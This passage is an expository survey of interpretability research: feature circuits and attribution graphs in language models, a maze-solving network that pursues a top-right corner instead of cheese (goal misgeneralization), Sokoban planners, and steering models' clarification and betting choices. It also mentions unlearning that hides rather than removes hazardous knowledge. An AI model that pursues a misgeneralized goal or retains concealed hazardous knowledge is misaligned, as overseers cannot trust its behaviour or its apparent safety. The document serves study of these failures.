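In circuits made of sparse features, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half of the behaviour. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error term counts as one node although it is a whole vector. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, where components respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

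The circuits that people can read are smaller and less faithful. For the sentences about the girl and the teacher, Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of how the models avoid matching the verb to the distracting noun "teacher", but it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

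The labels can be good enough to act on. In the first version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time because it relied mostly on gender. A person read the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5% without any training examples that separated gender from profession.

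### Attribution graphs

A sparse feature circuit averages over a dataset, so it describes a class of choices. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing a single choice on a single prompt. The researchers first build a simplified copy of the model, then produce an *attribution graph* that shows the exact effect of one feature on the next within that copy.

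They start by replacing the MLP layers. An autoencoder rewrites an activation as it stands, whereas a *transcoder* takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. With $h^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there and the predicted output of the layer are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell h^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

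JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The sum runs over earlier layers because a feature in this *cross-layer* design can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. One feature can therefore replace a chain of nearly identical features, which makes the graphs shorter.

Next they fit the copy to one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record where each attention head attends and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, and hold both fixed in the copy. At each layer and position, they also add an error node equal to the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true output. On this prompt the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

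The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of all the linear routes from the source to the target. A feature's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.8 from a "say a capital" feature and -0.3 from an error node. Its input is 3.5, so it fires if its threshold is 2.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the input would be 1.5, too low for it to fire.

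Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, so a person groups those with similar meanings by hand. Because the graph describes the copy, the last step is to edit the same features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

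Several groups have since re-implemented the method on open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

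In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" group and the capital-names group both activate a third group, which raises the score of the output token "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step route and the shortcut.

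The researchers then suppressed each group in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and the features that promote "Austin", but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

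The swap is the strongest evidence in the example. Damage to almost any part of the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. Part of the agreement between the graph and the tests is guaranteed, though, because the editing technique holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also had to use unusual values. To suppress a group of features, they set each one to a negative multiple of its original activation, which it never reaches by itself. To insert places other than US states, they sometimes had to inject the features much more strongly.

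### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

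Part of what is missing is in the error term. Marks and colleagues put it at 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, but a small share of the variance can have a large effect on a choice. The error vector $\varepsilon$ contributes $(u_{act} - u_{ask}) \cdot \varepsilon$ to the logit difference between acting and asking. Suppose an activation in the last layer has length 10 and the error makes up 10% of its squared length. The error vector then has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. If $u_{act} - u_{ask}$ has length 1 and the error points along it, the error alone shifts the logit difference by 3.2, enough to reverse most close decisions. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error terms from their circuits, performance collapsed.

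Errors also compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced by a transcoder and no error nodes. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, all chosen because the original was right but less than 80% confident. Restoring the error nodes raises the match to 100% but adds no explanation, because error nodes have no labels or incoming connections. Hanna and colleagues warn that if most of the influence on an output comes from error nodes, the graph may miss the important mechanism.

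Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also leaves out why an attention head attended to a particular token. It includes only the information the head moved from that token to another. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" and already supplies the "N". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. For Sam's draft, the omitted part could be the whole explanation. A head might attend to Sam's entry in the workspace rather than Kim's and copy it to the decision point, and the graph would show only the copying. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later found a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and to add these interactions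 to the graph.

The features a graph shows also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues tried sizes from 300,000 to 30 million features. In a larger dictionary, a general feature may *split* into several specific ones. If pruning removes features with an effect below 0.3, a feature with an effect of 1 stays in the small dictionary's graph. But if the large dictionary splits it into five features with an effect of 0.2 each, all five are removed from that graph.

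The sparsity penalty can also stop a feature from firing on some examples of its concept. Suppose the model represents Dallas by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "American city" and one for "Dallas". An accurate dictionary would use two active features, with a total strength of 2. But a single feature pointing along the sum of the directions reproduces the activation equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, so training favours it. The "Dallas" feature has *absorbed* the information about cities, and the "American city" feature fires for Chicago and Boston but not for Dallas. A researcher who ablates the "American city" feature on a prompt about Dallas will wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept there.

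Two dictionaries of the same size can also disagree. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. The result of the swap from Austin to Sacramento still holds because the swap changed the real model's output, even if another dictionary would have supplied different directions. But a list of the features behind a choice is only one of several possible lists. A finding is more secure if a second dictionary, trained from another seed, yields features that pass the same test.

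A successful edit does not remove everything that can produce a behaviour. If an experimenter suppresses the "Texas" features, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin remains, as does any copy of the information that another feature has absorbed. The behaviour may return on a prompt that favours a remaining route. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found something similar when they tested methods of "unlearning", extra training meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Feature edits probably leave at least as much behind, since unlearning changes a model's weights, while a feature edit only switches off a feature during one run.

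### Do features steer as well as their labels suggest?

If a feature really represents baseball, turning it up should make the model write about baseball. To set feature $i$ to a chosen strength $\alpha$ while leaving the rest of the activation alone, including the error, an experimenter computes

$$h_{new} = h + \big(\alpha - f_i(h)\big)\,v_i$$

In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares this kind of steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's replies. A language model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Sparse features did worse than a set of simple baselines, and plain prompting did best.

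In a May 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen reported that sparse features can outperform simple baselines. Their best features roughly matched the benchmark's figure for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. This only partly reverses the earlier result, because the features still scored below prompting.

The two experiments differed in how they labelled features, chose them and set the steering strength. AxBench used labels from Neuronpedia that language models had written. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little direct effect on the output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. AxBench used one strength for every feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each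 feature between 100 and 575.

Choosing the features clearly mattered, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the filter for output effects made only a modest difference. But prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to act on than many of the old descriptions. The design also favours the features because it starts from whatever the dictionary represents well. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

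Finding a feature that detects a concept is easier than finding one that produces it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best match to a given concept. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts chose. The best agent score for steering the model's output toward the concept was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. So even the experts' features were much weaker at controlling what the model wrote than at detecting the concept.

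The autoencoder's equation may be too simple. It treats a feature's strength as the intensity of a concept, and a sum of features as a combination of concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both assumptions. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a task of their own, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so one could object that the model would never produce them itself. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a defensible definition of a natural direction that would exclude them, though the experiments leave open that some directions do behave linearly. This is a reason to test a feature at about the strength it had in the original run, since the same direction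 may do something else at a very different strength.

### The case for going back to neurons

These difficulties would matter less if circuits could be built from neurons as well as from autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give circuits that are just as sparse. About 100 neurons were enough to control verb agreement, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed 1,500 or more to explain half of it. Much of the gap may come from how the two groups defined a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation vector, including those in the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues used the hidden units of the MLP layers. They also repeated the task of getting from a city to its state's capital, and again found small sets of neurons for the separate steps.

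Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the original evidence for superposition was misread. Part of that evidence was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons and then be reassembled later. Re-examination showed that nothing later in the network uses that combination. The neurons in the model's last layer had also seemed too mixed to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

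Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the percentages preliminary, and they depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job.

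A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

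The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. Because the largest model has far more neurons, its smaller share was still about twenty times as many neurons, which can be too many for a person to read. The explanation of a single choice may well grow longer as models grow.

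Neurons avoid some of the problems with dictionaries. They are the model's own units, and their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output, so there is no error term and no second dictionary that could give a different decomposition. Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs can use neurons in place of transcoder features, with the other steps unchanged. Attention patterns and the residual stream would still need separate explanations. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that information has to be compressed much more in the residual stream than in the MLP layers, and that superposition in both would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons could replace transcoders, but researchers would still need something like an autoencoder to read the residual stream.

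For tracing choices, the most relevant part of this work is about what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream. They read it with the J-lens, which averages derivatives over many token positions to find the words that an internal vector promotes (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a random mixture, and the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John, but in both cases its output promotes "John".

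In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. When they tried to make the model get a fact wrong by changing neurons, they usually had to change many, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron-level account of why a model said "Austin" would therefore be readable, but it would probably be a long list of small contributions, few of which could change the answer alone.

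## What decides where a maze-solving network goes?

A network's choice of path in a maze is easier to study than a language model's choice of word, because the options are easy to see and an experimenter can generate thousands of mazes and move one object at a time. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used these advantages to find out why a trained network takes one path rather than another.

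Di Langosco et al. (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network to demonstrate a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal. The network steers a mouse through a maze. At each step it receives a small colour picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse in one of four directions or leaves it where it is, with no memory of earlier steps. In training, it earned a reward only for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it headed for the top-right corner instead, and occasionally it stopped somewhere else.

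### Predicting the choice from the maze

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually run together for a while and then part at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training block.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so a forecaster who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held out from the fitting, which removes more than a third of the forecaster's errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger:

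- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the first write-up of the project, shows a mouse that makes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but won't make a two-square detour in another, where the cheese is further from the corner. An agent that simply pursued cheese would have no reason to behave like this.

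Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the regression accounted for the number of steps, as if cheese that looked close attracted the mouse more. This effect is stranger because the mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps affects how long it takes to reach the cheese. Turner and colleagues had expected the effect, based on shard theory's picture of influences triggered by context.

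The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The two distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, and dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks with training blocks from 3-by-3 to 15-by-15, including this network. In all 13, cheese-seeking decreased with more steps to the cheese and with a greater distance between the cheese and the corner. But the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in a fourth.

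### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel*. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, for 32,768 activations in total. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less inclined to seek cheese. The team inspected the other channels and found ten more that tracked the cheese's position.

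Mini and colleagues tested whether these 11 channels affect the choice by carrying the cheese's location. They used resample ablation, which replaces the channels' values with those from another maze. The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They may also carry other information, or the imported values may clash with the rest of the maze.

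A control experiment gives this result modest support. This time the team measured the average change in action probabilities across every open square of 30 mazes. Resampling the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when its location was random. Resampling 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, so those channels showed no sign of tracking the cheese. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast was weaker than they would expect if their account were right. However, averaging over all squares may hide the effect, because it gives forks, where the network chooses a route, the same weight as corridors.

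### Moving the target with one number

The team then tried to choose the mouse's destination by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position that corresponded to a chosen part of the maze. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to the target:

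$$P_{path} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. This difference compounds over a path. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

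Moving the cheese to the target square worked better than either edit. In mediation analysis terms, moving the cheese produces the total effect of its location, while editing the channels produces only the part that passes through them. If the cheese's location influenced the mouse only through these 11 channels, writing a new location into them should have worked as well as moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues therefore conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

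That conclusion is probably right, but some of the gap could come from the crudeness of the edit rather than from anything they missed. Real cheese produces a different pattern in each channel, whereas the edit wrote the same value, +1.0, into one position of all 11. A cleaner test would copy the complete contents of the 11 channels from a run on the same maze with cheese at the target. Any remaining gap would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

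The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. A member of the team guessed that, in the largest mazes, they could redirect the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The corner therefore still attracts the mouse when the apparent location of the cheese changes.

### A belief about cheese or a desire for it?

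Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. A commenter on the first write-up objected that channel 55 might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is, since a planner that wanted cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone altered its map. The team replied that a motivation must consist of simpler operations at some level, and that the cheese channels seem to feed computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

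This is a good objection, because redirecting the mouse doesn't show whether it follows heuristics or a plan. The stronger evidence against a single cheese-seeking goal comes from the mouse's behaviour, since how strongly the cheese attracts it depends on how close the cheese is to the corner.

Another experiment suggests that at least some of the edits change what the network detects. The team took the network's activations on a maze with cheese, subtracted its activations on the same maze without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved through the maze made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square, but adding the vector had no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtraction hides the cheese at one location, while addition signals cheese that the network has already detected. This would explain why the vector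 worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In some mazes, though, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as removing the cheese.

A vector for the top-right corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. An experimenter who tried only adding or only subtracting either vector could easily have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

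### A choice as a sum of pushes

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that select an action. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was much more active when the path went up.

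The author then looked at decision squares where this channel was highly active. When the cheese was in the training block, the path to it led up in 99.5% of cases, and the mouse almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path led up in only 39% of cases, but the mouse still went up in 95%. The final layers apparently respond to the channel as they did in training, even though it no longer reliably indicates the way to the cheese.

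Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But the path to the cheese rarely goes up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push would probably help, and the result isn't evidence of a separate goal of reaching the top-right corner.

The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a direction, the final layers add up the pushes, and the mouse takes the direction with the largest total. No single channel dominates, and in one maze the mouse still headed for the cheese after the author zeroed 16 of the channels that seemed most important. The hypothesis does not explain why some channels respond to the path to the corner. The author guesses that the network first learned to head for the corner, then learned to seek cheese, and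 never fully lost the first habit.

Newer experiments make that guess more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then retrained many of them on a different object. The retrained agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked.

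Brown and Young also gave each agent choices between pairs of objects that it had never faced in training. They fitted one score to each object, so that the difference between two scores set the odds of the choice, just as a logit difference does. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs held out from the fitting. A single stored goal could explain this consistency, but so could a set of rules that each responded to one colour or shape, if their contributions to an object's score added up. Brown and Young could also predict agents' preferences from their training histories, without examining the networks, so predictions from internal causes have another baseline to beat.

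### An agent with reflexes and an agent with plans

*Searching for Goals* (2025) looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The study first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, to identify the agent's current goal. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. Steering the agent along the directions the probes learned did not make it pursue other goals.

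Changing the agent's weights was more successful. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent further with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent and measure how well it does under the new reward.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) from the retrained agent into the original was enough to make the original perform as well. The author thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and that the extra training strengthens the relevant ones. There was no sign of a general goal setting that could point the agent at any target.

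The author calls the results on weights inconclusive. The probe results are inconclusive too, because the observation and inventory in Craftax often make the best next action obvious, so a probe on the observation can do well whether or not the agent represents a goal. The transplants show that a small change can redirect the agent, but the extra training may have created some of the new behaviour rather than strengthened an existing reflex.

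In Sokoban, a similar comparison gave the opposite result. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation. Together, the predictions formed a plan, which improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues then edited the plan in puzzles with a short route and a long one. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles, and edits to a box's path did so in 56% to 81%. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34%.

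Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) worked out how the weights of a similar agent build such plans. Some channels store the planned moves. The weights between them extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values spread back from obstacles to erase paths that won't work. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training produced an internal planner, an optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described.

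Even this planner relies on simple local rules. It usually chooses the shorter of two paths because that path connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent choose the longer one. The channels don't store a path's length or give shorter paths a higher value.

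## What tips the choices of language models?

In the maze network, researchers could find the location of the cheese in the activations, and editing it changed where the mouse went. In experiments on language models asking, betting and gambling, researchers have often found the fact a choice should depend on and edited it in the activations, but the choice stayed the same. Finding that fact is therefore not always enough to identify what tips the choice.

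### Turning needless questions into actions

The request to ship Sam's draft comes from the most detailed of these experiments, in which Zavattari and colleagues paired clear requests with identically worded ambiguous ones. In four of their five model families, the agent asked a question on 84% to 90% of the clear requests. In the fifth, Phi-4, it asked one on 36%.

The researchers had first studied a different failure, in which three models asked a question, received the answer and asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes. This happened because the prompt left out the agent's own earlier question, so the agent had no record of asking it. The models' internals were not the cause. When the researchers added the question to the prompt, the two models they retested stopped repeating it completely.

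The needless first question needed a look inside the model. The method had three steps:

1. Run the model on hundreds of paired requests, and label each reply with a fixed rule that has access to the right answer.
2. At the last token of the prompt, train a linear probe in each layer to predict whether the model will ask, using clear requests only. The probe's weights give a direction $d$ of length 1.
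3. Take new clear requests on which the model would ask, change the activation along $d$ at that one token, and see whether the model now acts.

The probes predicted the reply almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. This accuracy alone shows little, because each model always gave its most likely reply, and a classifier that saw only the contents of the prompt did nearly as well on one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The evidence about what tips the choice comes from the third step.

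The edit moves the activation to a chosen position $\alpha$ along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged, much as steering sets a sparse feature to a chosen strength. Let $\mu_{ask}$ and $\mu_{act}$ be the average positions along $d$ of training episodes in which the model asked and acted, respectively. The milder edit sets $\alpha = \mu_{act}$. The stronger edit goes beyond $\mu_{act}$ by the distance between the two averages, to $\alpha = \mu_{act} + (\mu_{act} - \mu_{ask})$. If the averages were 4 for asking and 1 for acting, the milder edit would set the position to 1 and the stronger one to -2.

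| Model | Depth of edited layer | Questions flipped, milder edit | Questions flipped, stronger edit | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 75% | 100% | 24 |

The researchers chose the layer using only training episodes, then ran the test episodes once. When Qwen wrote its whole reply after the stronger edit, it acted on the correct item 95% of the time. The edit used the same direction in every episode, so it could not have specified which item to ship, and the model must have identified the item from the prompt.

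Except in Phi-4, only the stronger edit, which pushes the activation past the average for acting, produces the high flip rates. The milder edit moves the activation exactly to that average, and in the other four families the model still asked at least 80% of the time. Position along $d$ can therefore control the reply, but it is only part of the difference between requests where these models normally act and requests where they ask.

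Random directions flipped at most one question in any model, but this is a weaker control than it sounds. The averages for asking and acting are almost the same along a random direction, so the milder edit hardly changes the activation. The researchers did not run the stronger edit on random directions, so the roughly zero rate for random directions can fairly be compared only with the 12% to 75% in the milder column.

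In a second, more demanding control, the researchers told the model in its system prompt either always to ask or never to ask, and took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions as a "style" direction. With the milder edit on Qwen, this direction flipped 5 of 74 questions, while the learned direction flipped 15. On gemma, the style direction flipped all 76 and the learned direction flipped 9. So in gemma, a direction made from explicit instructions controls the choice far better than one learned from the model's own needless questions.

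### Clear requests that still get a question

Qwen asked needless questions about requests that, on average, its activations represented as clear. To test whether models ask such questions because they mistake clear requests for ambiguous ones, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to tell the two apart, and called its output the model's belief. A negative score means "clear". Qwen's average score was -2.22 on clear requests that it asked about and -2.65 on clear requests that it acted on. Gemma, OLMo-3 and Nemo showed the same pattern.

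Editing the model's belief about whether a request was clear or ambiguous almost never changed whether it asked a question. Pushing the belief further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" on requests where the model had acted produced a question in 0 of 13 cases on Qwen and 1 of 12 on gemma.

The paper concludes that in four families the belief is correct but has no causal effect on the choice. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the researchers edited the belief in only two of the four. For OLMo-3 and Nemo, the only evidence is the probe scores and the fact that the belief direction is nearly perpendicular to the asking direction. The edits towards "ambiguous" also covered so few cases that the true rate at which they change the choice could be as high as 23% on Qwen and 35% on gemma. Every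 edit was at the last token of the prompt, so the edits would not detect a belief that had its effect at an earlier token.

The models' replies still fit the conclusion. Qwen asked for clarification on about 92% to 95% of the ambiguous requests and about 84% of the clear ones. A request's ambiguity hardly affected whether Qwen asked, although a probe could tell the two kinds of request apart.

Phi-4 behaved differently. It asked about nearly all of the ambiguous requests but only roughly a third of the clear ones. Its average belief score was -12 on the clear requests that it asked about and -41 on those that it acted on, so it tended to ask needless questions when its activations represented a request as less clear. Better detection of ambiguity might therefore stop Phi-4's needless questions, but would probably do little for the other four models. However, nobody edited the belief in Phi-4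 to test whether it causes the questions, and Phi-4 is the only model with this pattern.

The results also apply to a narrow set of models. A probe for asking needs examples of a model both asking and not asking when the request is clear, and only five of the thirteen families that the researchers considered did both. Of the other eight, three asked every time, two hardly ever asked even when the request was ambiguous, and three could not follow the reply format. The direction appeared in every family tested because the test excluded models whose behaviour never varied.

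A model's belief can help someone supervise it even if the belief has no effect on the reply. Zavattari and colleagues steered Qwen only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other predicted that the model would ask a question. In three runs of 200 episodes each, steering reduced failures from 86–95 per run to 16–24, and the model asked only two to four fewer of its roughly 93 justified questions. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made results slightly worse in every run.

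### Reading a risky bet and changing it

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied what determines how much a language model bets. Six models played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When the bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, this rose to 5% to 72%, depending on the model.

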